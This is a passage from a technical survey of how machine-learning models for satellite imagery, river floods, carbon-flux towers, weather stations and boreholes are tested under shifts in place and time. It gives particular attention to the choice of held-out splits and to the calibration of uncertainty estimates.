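PovertyMap holds out countries but not years, whereas FMoW, the other satellite task in *WILDS*, varies the year. In FMoW, a model sorts images into 62 categories of building and land use, such as shopping mall or road bridge. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) lists 76,863 training images, 19,915 validation images and 22,108 test images. The training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015, and the test images from 2016 onwards.

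FMoW's score is a model's accuracy in the worst of five world regions, because some regions have far fewer images than others. All five regions occur in the training data, so FMoW tests models on new years but not on unseen regions.

Neither task is scored on uncertainty. PovertyMap's score is the correlation between predicted and true wealth in urban or rural places, whichever is lower. Adding one unit to every test prediction would not change this correlation, but the model's conformal intervals, which extend 0.79 either way, would then miss most of the true values. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) evaluates Bayesian neural networks at large scale on shifts from *WILDS*.

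Two later papers apply conformal prediction to FMoW. For a classifier, this method produces a set of categories that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) used only images from 2016, with all five regions in both the training and the calibration data. Coverage was 88.6% with a median of about seven categories per set, and Asia and Europe were the most difficult regions. Coverage can therefore fall short in some regions even when neither the year nor the region is new.

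*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated prediction sets on one region at a time. Sets calibrated on regions with plenty of data, such as Europe and the Americas, were smaller and had worse coverage in their worst region than sets calibrated on regions with little data. The paper's own method reaches about 90% coverage even in the worst region, but it needs labelled images from every region it is meant to cover, so it offers no such protection in regions without them.

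### Separate tests for new times and new places

*Multi-modal learning for geospatial vegetation forecasting* (Benson, Robin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GreenEarthNet, a dataset that separates the effects of date and place more clearly. Models predict how green the vegetation in a square 2.56 km wide will be over the next 100 days. Their inputs are ten satellite images from the previous 50 days, an elevation map, and the weather for all 150 days.

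| Data | Places | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Training | training regions in Europe | 2017–2020 |
| Validation | close to training places | 2020 |
| New times | same as validation | 2021–2022 |
| New places | outside the training regions | 2017–2019 |
| New times and places | same as new places | 2021–2022 |

The dataset has 23,816 training examples, 245 validation examples and 800 examples from new places. Benson and colleagues chose new places outside the training regions because nearby places share weather, even if their satellite images don't overlap.

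Validation and new times differ in years but not in places, and so do the last two rows. If the later years reduce accuracy more in unfamiliar places than in familiar ones, the two changes make each other worse. The canonical split of the Shifts weather data can't show this. The effect of place is less certain, because no location appears as both familiar and unfamiliar, and the new places may be harder to predict anyway. Benson and colleagues also compare each model with the average greenness for the time of year, which helps account for such differences.

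The tests are easier than real forecasting in two ways. Every test covers the same four parts of the growing season, from March to November, so models are tested on new years but not on new seasons. They also receive the actual weather for the 100 days, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. An interval that fitted the errors in these tests would therefore be too narrow in practice.

The measures are correlation, error, error relative to natural variation, and bias, none of which measures uncertainty. It would be easy to add prediction intervals, calibrate them on the validation examples, and measure their coverage separately in each of the three tests. The 245 examples might be too few for this, since pixels from the same square are far from independent.

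### Foundation models for satellite images

Several dozen *geospatial foundation models* now exist. These are large networks, trained on satellite or aerial images, that users adapt to many tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found no calibration measure in any of 152 papers on such models. The team then tested the calibration of 16 image networks, half of them trained on satellite or aerial images. They kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

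The shifts were artificial clouds, sensor noise and blur, in five grades of severity. On clear images, the average calibration error was 0.034 for the geospatial models and 0.038 for the general ones. At the third grade of cloud, calibration error exceeded 0.2 for 15 of the 16 models, and average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Almost all the models became overconfident, the geospatial ones more so than the general ones. The calibration ranking on clear images barely predicted the ranking under cloud.

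The usual remedies helped little. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, left the geospatial models' calibration error at 0.40, and ensembles of five classifiers reduced it only partly. A Bayesian classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions hardly improved accuracy when the corruption was severe.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that geospatial models stay confident when a cloud covers the image because their internal features change less, even though they lose just as much accuracy. This supports the earlier concern that DANN and similar methods may suppress signs that a network's predictions are unreliable. However, the evidence is only a correlation across 15 networks, and one model with very stable features, Panopticon, was the least overconfident.

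As with the distorted photographs of Ovadia and colleagues, these results may not carry over to a real shift such as a new country. EarthShift, a benchmark described in *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026), uses real changes of region, period and sensor. Lehmann and colleagues report that these changes made the models in EarthShift roughly 15% to 20% worse, and that training on satellite images gave them no advantage, but EarthShift measures only accuracy. *SHRUG-FM* (2025) maps floods, landslides and burn scars, and withholds unreliable predictions by combining the model's uncertainty with signs that the terrain or the network's features are unusual. Its evaluation measures the errors that remain, but does not test whether the stated probabilities are correct.

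## River gauges and other station networks: unseen stations in later years

A river basin is the land that drains to a given point on a river, and only a few per cent of the world's basins have a gauge that measures flow. Poorer countries tend to publish less flow data, although most of the people at risk from floods live in low- and middle-income countries. A flood model for these places has to work in basins with no training record, just as the wealth models had to work in countries without surveys. Basins without gauges are called *ungauged basins*, and the International Association of Hydrological Sciences made them its theme for 2003 to 2012. It later reported that much of the success during that period was in gauged basins.

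### What recent readings from a new station are worth

A new station is a much easier test if the model receives the station's latest readings. Suppose a model's error at each station is the sum of a fixed offset, caused by terrain or soil that no input describes, and noise that changes from day to day. Both are normal with mean zero, and the variance is 4 for the offset across stations and 1 for the noise. At a training station the model has learned the offset, so only the noise remains, and an interval of ±1.645 contains 90% of the true values. The table shows how often the same interval contains the true value elsewhere.

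| Station | Mean squared error | Coverage of the ±1.645 interval |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 1.0 | 90% |
| New, no readings | 5.0 | 54% |
| New, one recent reading | 1.8 | 78% |
| New, ten recent readings | 1.1 | 88% |

In the last two rows, the model compares its past predictions with the readings and subtracts its best estimate of the offset. After one reading, that estimate is four fifths of the latest error. Real offsets vary with season and weather, so ten readings from a dry week would help less in a flood.

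The Shifts weather models and the flood and carbon models below receive no station readings. REMIND, the last forecaster in this section, receives twelve readings, but only from stations in its training data. None of these studies tests a model on an unseen station while giving it recent readings from that station.

### Floods at gauges left out of training

*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to forecast river flow worldwide. Google uses a system based on this network to publish forecasts for over 80 countries. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal state forward. One part processes the past 365 days of weather, and a second part processes the weather forecast for the coming week. The inputs also include fixed facts about the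 basin, such as its size and elevation. Flow readings are not used as inputs, because many places have none in real time and because the comparison system does not use them.

The data come from 5,680 gauges and cover 1984 to 2021. Nearing and colleagues held out gauges and years together:

1. They divided the gauges at random into ten groups and trained on nine groups to predict the tenth.
2. They also divided the record by date, and used no training data from any gauge within a year of any test data.
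3. They repeated this until they had predictions for every gauge and every year from a model trained on neither.

In the Bangladesh rainfall study, a model could use other stations' records from the day it had to predict. The one-year gap between training and test data prevents that here. However, a gauge upstream on the same river may still be in the training data, and the network can learn from its records from other years how that river responds to rain. Nearing and colleagues also held out whole continents, climate zones and groups of separate watersheds, but their main scores come from the random groups. The test years are also not always later than the training years. A network trained on both earlier and later decades has an easier task than one that must forecast a river's flow after a change such as a new dam.

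They compared the network with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system, which simulates rivers on a grid of about 5 km. GloFAS's developers tune it to measured flows, and retuning it for every split would have taken too much computation. Some of its test scores therefore come from gauges and years used to tune it, which favours GloFAS. But the network receives two rainfall estimates, one from satellites and one from rain gauges, that GloFAS does not use directly. The comparison is between two whole systems, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from machine learning.

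### Scores by size of flood and by continent

A flood with a five-year *return period* is a flow that the river reaches or exceeds once every five years on average. Nearing and colleagues calculated the threshold for each gauge twice, once from the measured flows and once from the model's flows. A prediction counts as correct if both series cross their own thresholds within two days of each other. A model that always predicted half the true flow would therefore score perfectly. This test suits warnings that the river will be unusually high, but a high score doesn't mean the model predicts the right amount of water.

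The next table compares F1 scores for same-day predictions at each gauge. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted floods that happened) and recall (the share of floods the model predicted).

| Return period | Gauges | Network better | Equal | GloFAS better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3,638 | 64% | 1% | 35% |
| 2 years | 3,673 | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| 5 years | 3,360 | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 10 years | 2,920 | 49% | 27% | 24% |

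Ties become more common because a 38-year record contains only about four ten-year floods, and both systems probably miss all of them at many gauges.

The network's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day predictions. They were significantly better for one-year floods and not significantly different for two-year and five-year floods. Nearing and colleagues had no full-year archive of forecasts from the current GloFAS version, so they could not compare the two systems at the same lead time.

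Reliability varies greatly between continents. For five-year floods, GloFAS's mean F1 ranges from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe, and the network's from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. The network scores higher on every continent and for every return period, except for one-year floods in Africa and five-year and ten-year floods in Asia, where the difference is not significant. If precision and recall were equal at the network's South American F1 of 0.21, about four in five of its warnings would be false and it would miss about four in five floods.

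On two standard measures of the whole flow record, the network does at least about as well at unseen gauges as GloFAS does at the gauges used to tune it. These comparisons don't show how much accuracy the network loses by having no record from the gauge. *ML framework for global river flood predictions based on the Caravan dataset* (2022) gives a rough indication of that loss for a different LSTM. Its RMSE was 2.13 mm of water a day at gauges within the dataset and 2.59 mm at gauges elsewhere in the world, 22% higher, though the rivers elsewhere may be harder to predict. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) tests new years and new basins separately. Its LSTM scored about the same as GloFAS on both tests, but the new basins share their years with the training data, so neither test changes date and place together.

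Nearing and colleagues also trained a second model to predict, from mapped characteristics of a basin, whether the network's F1 there would be above or below its average. The prediction was right for 73% of gauges. The most useful characteristics were basin size, elevation and two measures related to dryness, and the network generally did better in smaller basins. These predictions give some warning about where the network will be unreliable, but not on which days. A similar model could not reliably identify where GloFAS would beat the network. It predicted that the network would do better at 70% of the gauges where GloFAS was better.

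### Testing the predicted range of river flow

For each day and lead time, the flood network already outputs its uncertainty as an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which can spread further on one side of its peak than on the other. This suits rivers, since flow can rise tenfold after a storm but can't fall below zero. Nearing and colleagues trained three such networks, averaged their medians and scored only the result, so the flood scores don't measure how reliable the predicted range is. *AIFL* (2026), a later global river model, is deterministic, so it has no range to score.

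The method for producing these distributions comes from Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling*. They compared four ways to add uncertainty to an LSTM, using 531 river basins in the United States. Three were *mixture density networks*, which combine several simple distributions:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,p_k(y\mid x),\qquad \sum_k w_k(x)=1 .$$

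The network computes the weights w and the shape of each distribution p from each input x, so a mixture can put most of its probability on ordinary flow and a little on a flood. The fourth method was dropout, which Malinin and colleagues also tried on the weather data.

They tested calibration with a *probability plot*. For each day, they noted where the measured flow fell within the predicted distribution. If the distributions are reliable, 10% of measured flows fall below the predicted 10% level, 20% below the 20% level, and so on, so the plot follows the diagonal.

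Klotz and colleagues read points above the diagonal as underconfidence and points below it as overconfidence, which is right only for the upper half of the plot. If the distributions are too narrow on both sides, perhaps 20% of flows fall below the 10% level and only 80% below the 90% level. The points then lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

Like average coverage, a pooled plot can hide opposite faults in different basins, so Klotz and colleagues also made the comparison for each basin. A model could still pass by ignoring the weather and predicting the basin's usual range of flows every day, so they also measured how narrow the predicted distributions were. A narrower distribution is better only if it is also reliable. Their measures of width include the standard deviation and the distance between the 10% and 90% levels.

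All four methods were strong baselines, and the mixture networks did better than dropout. Earlier evidence on dropout was mixed. Klotz and colleagues cite a study of one river basin in which dropout gave wider and more reliable ranges than an ensemble, and a study of soil moisture in which dropout understated the uncertainty.

The test probably held out years but not basins, because Klotz and colleagues followed the standard practice for this dataset, which normally keeps all 531 basins in training and tests them in other years. Their models use weather and basin descriptions as input, not recent flow, but training on a basin's own record lets them learn its offset. Good calibration in this test would therefore not guarantee good calibration at an ungauged site, as the 54% coverage in the first table illustrates. Applying the probability plot to the flood network's distributions at its held-out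 gauges would test calibration at ungauged sites directly.

### Towers that measure carbon exchange

About 500 towers with public data measure how much carbon dioxide the land around them takes up and releases. Together they cover less than 0.015% of the world's land, so researchers train models on the tower data to estimate these flows elsewhere. *CarbonFluxBench* (Rozanov, Renganathan and colleagues, 2026) tests such models at unseen sites, using 1.17 million daily records from 474 towers between 2000 and 2024.

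The models predict the carbon that plants take up, the carbon that plants and soil release, and the net exchange. Their inputs are satellite measurements, weather, vegetation type and climate type, but no carbon readings from the test tower. Rozanov and colleagues split the towers in two ways. One split keeps the mix of vegetation types similar in training and test data (371 training and 103 test towers), and the other does the same for climate types (379 and 95).

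Both divisions hold out towers but not years, so the training and test data cover the same period. Rozanov and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test on unseen vegetation types and climates, but every type occurs in both the training and test data, so the test sites are new but of familiar kinds. Some may be very close to training sites, since the towers listed include six at Rosemount, Minnesota, and ten from one 2019 field campaign in Wisconsin.

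The scores are R² values, calculated separately for each tower. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting that tower's average, which nobody would know at a new site. A model that followed every rise and fall exactly but was always too high by one standard deviation of the tower's readings would score 0. A few recent readings would let it correct most of that error.

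The table gives the median over test towers, with the lower quartile in brackets. LightGBM uses boosted trees and takes one day of data at a time, while CT-LSTM and TAM-RL take 30 days. TAM-RL was designed to transfer between sites.

| Division and target | LightGBM | CT-LSTM | TAM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation, uptake | 0.54 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.18) | 0.57 (0.25) |
| Vegetation, release | 0.35 (−0.51) | 0.45 (−0.24) | 0.39 (−0.25) |
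| Vegetation, net exchange | 0.22 (−0.16) | 0.14 (−0.09) | 0.20 (−0.10) |
| Climate, uptake | 0.61 (0.29) | 0.65 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Climate, release | 0.54 (0.19) | 0.49 (0.02) | 0.59 (0.05) |
| Climate, net exchange | 0.28 (0.05) | 0.30 (−0.05) | 0.27 (0.06) |

Net exchange is the hardest target because it is a small difference between two large quantities, so a modest error in either can be larger than the difference itself. Rozanov and colleagues conclude that TAM-RL is more robust at difficult sites, where its lower quartile is consistently higher. But among the nine models they tested, TAM-RL has the best lower quartile in only two of the six rows. LightGBM has the best in two others, uptake and release under the climate division.

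The scores are mostly higher under the climate division, but this doesn't show that a new climate is easier than new vegetation, because neither division withholds a whole type from training. The vegetation division also puts half the towers of each very rare type into the test set, which may make it harder.

Rozanov and colleagues leave scores for individual climates and vegetation types to future work. These scores would be uncertain anyway, because the climate test set has four tropical and two polar towers, and the vegetation test set has one tower each for snow and ice, cities, and open water. They also leave uncertainty to future work. They trained ten versions of each model with different random seeds but used them only to average the predictions. Comparing the disagreement among those versions with the errors at each test tower would need no new measurements.

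### Forecasting from similar past cases

*When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents REMIND, a forecaster that relies heavily on recent readings. It takes the last 12 readings from every station in a network and predicts a distribution for each of the next 12. The tests use daily flow in seven US river basins, traffic recorded every five minutes at 581 road sensors, and wind speed recorded every ten minutes at 103 locations. For wind, REMIND predicts the next two hours from the previous two.

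It first searches its stored records for periods when the whole network had similar readings. It then refines the search for each station by also considering past readings from neighbouring stations and from others whose readings tend to rise and fall with that station's. The similarity of two periods is exp(−d/τ), where d is the sum of the absolute differences between their readings, and the constant τ controls how fast similarity falls as d grows.

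REMIND makes two forecasts from these cases. The memory forecast takes what happened next in each similar case, adjusts it slightly and averages the results. The deviation forecast starts from the current readings and adds a correction based on how they differ from the past cases. A weight g between 0 and 1 combines them. Training pushes g higher, giving the memory forecast more weight, when the past cases are similar to the present and their outcomes agree.

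The spread of past outcomes is informative even when the inputs are familiar. Lv and colleagues took the third of the wind test data with the closest past matches and split it into groups by that spread.

| Spread of past outcomes | Average g | Mean absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 1.35 | 0.078 |
| Medium | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.088 |
| High | 0.38 | 1.78 | 0.099 |

Errors are 32% larger where the past outcomes vary most. A method that only checks whether the inputs are unusual would miss this. But the spread in past outcomes can reveal only the kinds of ambiguity already in the records. If a new dam changed how a river responds to rain, the past outcomes might all be similar but wrong for the changed river, and g would stay high.

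### How REMIND's stated uncertainty behaves

If the two forecasts have means μ₁ (memory) and μ₂ (deviation) and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the combined variance is

$$g\,\sigma_1^2+(1-g)\,\sigma_2^2+g(1-g)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 .$$

The last term raises the variance when the two forecasts disagree. Suppose the memory forecast is 10 with a variance of 1, and the deviation forecast is 14 with a variance of 2. The combined variance is 2.54 with g = 0.9, 5.5 with g = 0.5, and 3.34 with g = 0.1. Under a severe shift, when REMIND gives little weight to memory, disagreement therefore adds little to the stated uncertainty, which then depends mainly on the deviation forecast's own variance, learned from the training data.

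### REMIND against its rivals

Lv and colleagues relied on naturally occurring changes rather than constructing a shift. They used 60% of each record for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, presumably in order of time. The test would then cover the last 48 of 240 days for wind, and about seven years for rivers, which includes every season. The stations are the same throughout. For networks whose stations changed over time, Lv and colleagues kept only those present for the whole period.

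They compared REMIND with eight methods that predict distributions and four that predict single values but are designed for shifts. They divided CRPS, the score for whole distributions, by the size of the true values, so it has no units.

| Data | Error, REMIND | Error, best of eight | Error, best of four | CRPS, REMIND | CRPS, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 8.73 | 8.93 | 8.85 | 0.223 | 0.258 |
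| Traffic | 16.63 | 17.91 | 16.60 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| Wind speed | 1.72 | 1.93 | 1.76 | 0.103 | 0.122 |

REMIND's CRPS is 13% better than the next-best method's for rivers and 16% better for wind, but less than 2% better for traffic. Its mean absolute error is only slightly better than that of the methods designed for shifts. For rivers, the gap of 0.12 is smaller than the spread between repeated runs (0.14 to 0.16). For traffic, STRAP, which also retrieves past cases, does slightly better than REMIND.

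The reason for the gains in wind is less clear. Removing the weight g raises REMIND's mean absolute error from 1.72 to 3.01, and removing either one of its two forecasts raises it to about 3. All of these reduced versions do worse than all eight rivals, whose errors are at most 2.45. The reduced versions may have needed retuning, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much each part contributes.

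In another test, Lv and colleagues added random noise to the retrieved wind records. At the highest noise level, REMIND's error rose by 30% and STRAP's by 56%, while REMIND's average g fell from 0.74 to 0.24. REMIND can therefore rely less on visibly poor matches. They also grouped the wind test data by distance from the training data, and the combined forecast had the lowest mean absolute error in every group. They don't report coverage, so it is unclear whether REMIND's intervals would contain the stated share of true values on the most shifted days.

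To forecast at a new station, REMIND would need a factor specific to that station as well as 12 recent readings. Its search could use similar cases from neighbouring stations, but the adjustment in its memory forecast includes a factor for each station in the training network, and a new station has none. Someone would have to estimate the factor from the new station's first readings or copy one from a similar station.

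## How to choose what to hold out

A test supports a claim about future use only if the held-out data are new to the model in the same ways that the future data will be. A weather service that will keep using the same stations needs to test its model on dates later than those in the training data. A service that is expanding into a new country also needs to test on stations left out of training. The grid sorts these situations by place and time.

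| | Period covered by the training data | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| **Known stations** | What did this station miss while its sensor was broken? Test on random rows | What will this station measure next season? Test on a later period |
| **New stations** | What were conditions where nobody measured? Test on whole stations or blocks of land | What will a new station measure next season? Test on new stations in a later period |

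One trained model can fill all four cells. Suppose 100 stations have five years of readings each. If a developer holds out 20 stations and the last year, 64% of the rows remain for training, apart from a small sample kept for the top-left cell. The other three cells use the known stations' last year (16% of the rows), the new stations' first four years (16%) and the new stations' last year (4%).

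Suppose the RMSE is 1.5 °C at known stations in the training period, 1.9 °C at known stations in the last year, 1.8 °C at new stations in the training period and 2.6 °C at new stations in the last year. The last year adds 0.4 °C at known stations but 0.8 °C at new ones:

$$(2.6-1.8)-(1.9-1.5)=0.4 .$$

So 0.4 °C of the error comes from the combination of new place and new time. If the 20 held-out stations are harder to predict by the same amount every year, that amount cancels out of the calculation. The canonical split of the Shifts weather data fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the Bangladesh rainfall study lacks the bottom-left one, so neither allows this calculation.

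### Five designs

Holding out random rows is the simplest choice, but it leaves near-copies of most test rows in the training data. Holding out whole stations keeps all of a station's readings together, in either the training set or the test set.

The rows that set the width of prediction intervals also need to come from stations the model has not trained on. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) show why in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, using records of jet engines wearing out. Each engine, like a station, supplies many similar rows. The researchers set the margin of 95% conformal intervals once on engines the model had not trained on and once on random rows from engines it had partly trained on. On new engines, the intervals contained 96% of the true values with the first method and 90% with the second, because the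 model's errors on engines it has partly trained on are too small to set a margin for new ones. In the worst band of remaining engine life, the figures were 90% and 78%.

A held-out station may still have a training station a few kilometres away. Spatial blocks avoid most of this by withholding all stations in a square of land, though stations near the edge keep close neighbours outside it. If stations are spread evenly over a block with sides of length a, the share within a distance d of its edge is

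$$1-\left(1-\frac{2d}{a}\right)^2 .$$

If weather is similar up to 20 km away, 96% of the stations in a 50 km block are too close to the edge to be separate from the next block. That share falls to 64% in a 100 km block and 36% in a 200 km block. Larger blocks separate the data better, but there are fewer of them, and one may contain the only mountains in the dataset.

If the model reads a stretch of past data, a later test period needs a gap before it. When each input covers L readings and the next input starts s readings later, the two share (L − s)/L of their readings. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) used inputs of up to 700 readings with a step of one reading, so neighbouring inputs of the maximum length shared 99.86% of their readings. A gap of L readings removes the overlap, but the gap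 needs to be longer if weather patterns last longer than that.

Holding out stations and periods together leaves the most data unused. If only the bottom-right cell matters, the developer in the example can't use 32% of the rows for training or testing. The global flood study spread this data loss over many training runs.

### Three splits of the same boreholes

*In-context learning enables continental-scale subsurface temperature prediction from sparse local observations* (O'Malley, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) predicts underground temperatures, for which measurements are scarce because drilling is expensive. A neural network takes the target's position and depth and 20 temperatures measured nearby, and outputs a probability for each of 128 temperature ranges. The researchers pooled measurements from the United States, Alberta, Australia and the United Kingdom and held out data in three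 different ways, each time keeping about 90% for training.

| Split | Nearby measurements the network receives during the test | Mean absolute error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Random measurements | From the training data, occasionally from the same borehole | 3.9 |
| Whole boreholes | From the training data, never from the same borehole | 4.2 |
| Blocks of 1° by 1° | From the held-out data, excluding the target itself | 4.9 |

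Holding out whole boreholes gives an error 8% higher than holding out random measurements, and holding out blocks gives an error 26% higher. The difference for whole boreholes is small partly because over 95% of the US wells have only one measurement, so a random split rarely puts measurements from the same well in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole weather stations can make a larger difference, because each station has thousands of readings that a random split would divide between the two sets.

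The block figure does not show how well the network would predict in a region without boreholes, because the network received measurements from the held-out blocks during the test, although it had not trained on them. O'Malley and colleagues describe this as a test of prediction from a few local observations. In their main experiment, which used only US training data, cutting the local measurements from 20 to one raised the error from 4.75 to 6.15 °C in the United States and from 6.17 to 7.50 °C in Australia. With no local measurements, the error would presumably be even higher.

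An unseen region can also be easier to predict than the training region. The US-trained network had an error of 2.2 °C in Alberta, less than half its error on held-out US measurements. Perhaps Alberta's boreholes are shallower or closer together.

### When separated tests are too pessimistic

Researchers disagree about how often to use spatially separated tests. Those in favour argue that neighbouring sites resemble each other, so a random test set makes a model look more accurate than it will be elsewhere. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, cite Roberts and colleagues (2017) and Meyer and colleagues (2018) as the methodological basis for separating tests in space and time. Farajpoor and Narimani accept a random split for testing how well a model fills gaps within the sampled data, and object only when someone uses it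 to support a claim about a new event, place or sensor.

A map's accuracy is its average error over the whole area, and most of that area may be close to a training site. If so, testing only on remote sites makes the map look worse than it is. Linnenbrink and colleagues give this warning for training sites scattered at random.

Suppose the mean squared error is 1 °C² on the 80% of a map that lies within 20 km of a training site, and 4 °C² on the remaining 20%. The mean squared error of the whole map is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 °C², so its RMSE is 1.26 °C. The table shows the results three tests would give.

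| Test sites | Share more than 20 km from a training site | RMSE (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites from a clustered network | 2% | 1.03 |
| Large held-out blocks | 100% | 2.00 |
| New sites drawn at random from the map | 20% | 1.26 |

The random split underestimates the error here because the measuring sites cluster together, and the block test overestimates it because it leaves out the well-covered 80%. If nobody can measure at new sites, weighting the near and remote errors 80:20 also gives 1.26 °C, provided the remote test sites resemble the remote parts of the map.

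Even the right average is a poor guide to the errors at a remote place. If the errors are normal, a margin of 1.645 °C contains 90% of the true values near the training sites but only 59% far from them. A margin of 3.29 °C, chosen using remote blocks, contains 90% of the true values far away but is twice as wide as necessary nearby.

Both sides are right, but about different uses. For a map's average accuracy, the test sites should be about as far from the training sites as the map's locations typically are, and a random split of well-scattered sites achieves this. Testing predictions, or their intervals, for a country without stations requires holding out whole regions. Either test must also hold out dates to cover a new season.

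### What published studies test

Farajpoor and Narimani read 137 studies that apply machine learning to floods, wildfires, droughts and other hazards, and recorded which test each study used for its main result.

| Test behind the main result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 48 | 35.0% |
| Held-out event, such as one flood | 31 | 22.6% |
| Held-out time | 27 | 19.7% |
| Held-out region | 25 | 18.2% |
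| Spatial block | 7 | 5.1% |
| Held-out sensor | 2 | 1.5% |

A study can appear in several rows, so the shares can't be added up. The counts don't show how many studies held out a region and a period together, though the number can't be more than 25. The 137 studies came from keyword searches sorted by relevance, so the percentages may not hold for the field as a whole.

Ninety-eight of the studies included a test on a new event, region, period or sensor. At most 85 studies in the table took their main result from such a test, so at least 13 ran one but based their main result on something else. Only 16 studies reported any method for uncertainty, and only two reported explicitly calibrated probabilities.

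Foundation models are first trained on huge image archives, which may already include the test region. If so, withholding that region from the second round of training does not make it new to the network. Farajpoor and Narimani recommend stating whether the test places, dates and sensors occur in the archives.

### Shifts of graded size

A single shifted test set can show that a model fails, but not how much the data can change before it does. Lawal and colleagues test 12 ways of building 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, with three sizes of shift. For each dataset, they choose a quantity that will change once the model is in use, such as the air temperature at a power plant.

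1. *No shift.* They split the rows at random.
2. *Mild shift.* A row enters the training pool with probability 1/(1 + e^{1.5z}), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen quantity exceeds its mean. A row one standard deviation below the mean has an 82% chance of entering, and a row one above has an 18% chance. All other rows form the test set, so both sets cover the full range.
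3. *Severe shift.* They train below a threshold and test above it. For the power plant, the test set is the hottest quarter of the hours.

The rules differ slightly for two datasets that have no suitable quantity among their inputs. The table gives average coverage for three of the methods. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty estimates grow with distance from the training inputs.

| Method (target 95%) | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group of rows | Severe shift |
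|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Gaussian process with conformal margin | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |

Under severe shift, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. The twelfth, weighted conformal prediction, gave an infinitely wide interval for 85% of the test rows. The Gaussian process had the best coverage of the 11, but its intervals were on average two thirds as wide as the target's range. The average results under mild shift alone would have suggested a modest problem.

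Severe shift takes different forms in different datasets. The 11 methods averaged 46% coverage where the test inputs lay beyond the training range, and 81% in the two datasets where the test and training inputs overlapped but the relation between inputs and target changed.

One of those two resembles the weather problem. A cheap air-quality sensor stood beside an accurate instrument on an Italian street, and the models learned to correct the sensor's readings using data from before December 2004. At most 1.6% of the winter values in any input column fell outside the training range. In one run, the Gaussian process's intervals still covered only 69% to 74% of the true values in each month from December to March. Their coverage was close to target on randomly held-out hours from before December, so that test did not reveal the problem.

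Lawal and colleagues also chose each model's settings on held-out rows from the training pool. Settings that did better on those rows tended to do better under no shift and mild shift, but there was no relation under severe shift (rank correlation 0.04).

### A reference model trained without the shift

Retraining on the missing climates and months gave some idea of how much of the weather error was due to the shift. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, build an unshifted reference into the benchmark. Their models predict the paths of vehicles and other road users. They train every model once on a random split, as the reference, and once on each of several shifted splits, all drawn from the same set of about 45,000 recorded driving scenes.

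In one shifted split, Navarro and colleagues hold out the 15% of scenes with the most road users that have no influence on the car, such as vehicles parked nearby. They remove these road users from the held-out scenes, which should barely change a good model's predictions. They measure error as the distance between a vehicle's true end point and the closest of six predicted end points. Averaged over five models, this error was 0.57% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes under the random split, but 21.08% higher under the shifted split.

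The reference model's results rule out an ordinary difference between validation and test data as the cause. They don't rule out that the held-out scenes are harder for any model, because Navarro and colleagues score the reference model on its own random test scenes. To tell whether the held-out scenes are harder or just unlike the training data, they would need a reference model trained on both kinds of scene and scored on the same held-out scenes. The weather experiment also lacks this comparison.

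The benchmark also has a stability score, which compares a model's errors under the random split with its errors under the shifted one. A score of 1 means no loss. One network, MTR, scores 0.991 although its end-point error rises by 21% from validation to test scenes. The score averages five measures, including the rate of predicted collisions, which improves sharply, probably because the altered scenes contain fewer road users to collide with. Without that measure, the score is about 0.93, calculated here from the published errors. Reporting the measures separately is safer.

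### What a small test cannot estimate

Platte and colleagues treat testing a model as a physical measurement, which should be reported with a list of all its sources of uncertainty. Their networks use a phone's magnetic sensor to work out which stretch of a mine gallery someone is in. The score is precision, the share of the model's answers for a location that are correct, averaged over all locations. Median precision was 0.992 under a random split, 0.797 when the test phone was absent from training, and 0.532 when the person was new as well. For identical model settings, the random split overestimated precision by 0.14 for a new phone and by 0.41 for a new person.

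The random split also didn't help in choosing a model. Among the 96 settings with usable inputs, its ranking had almost no relation to the ranking for a new phone or a new person. The rankings in those two harder tests agreed well with each other (a correlation of 0.82).

The team returned to one mine after 34 months with a newer phone and tested the old networks without retraining. The 299 networks trained with one model setting had a median precision of 0.41 on the locations still accessible, where guessing would score about 0.02. The team also listed uncertainties for this result.

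| Source of uncertainty | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Chance differences between training runs | The middle half of the scores spans 0.012 to 0.015 for stable settings |
| Which locations the test happened to include | 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.48 |
| Changes in the sensors' calibration | Not recorded |
| Which walks the test happened to include | Cannot be estimated, because there were only two |

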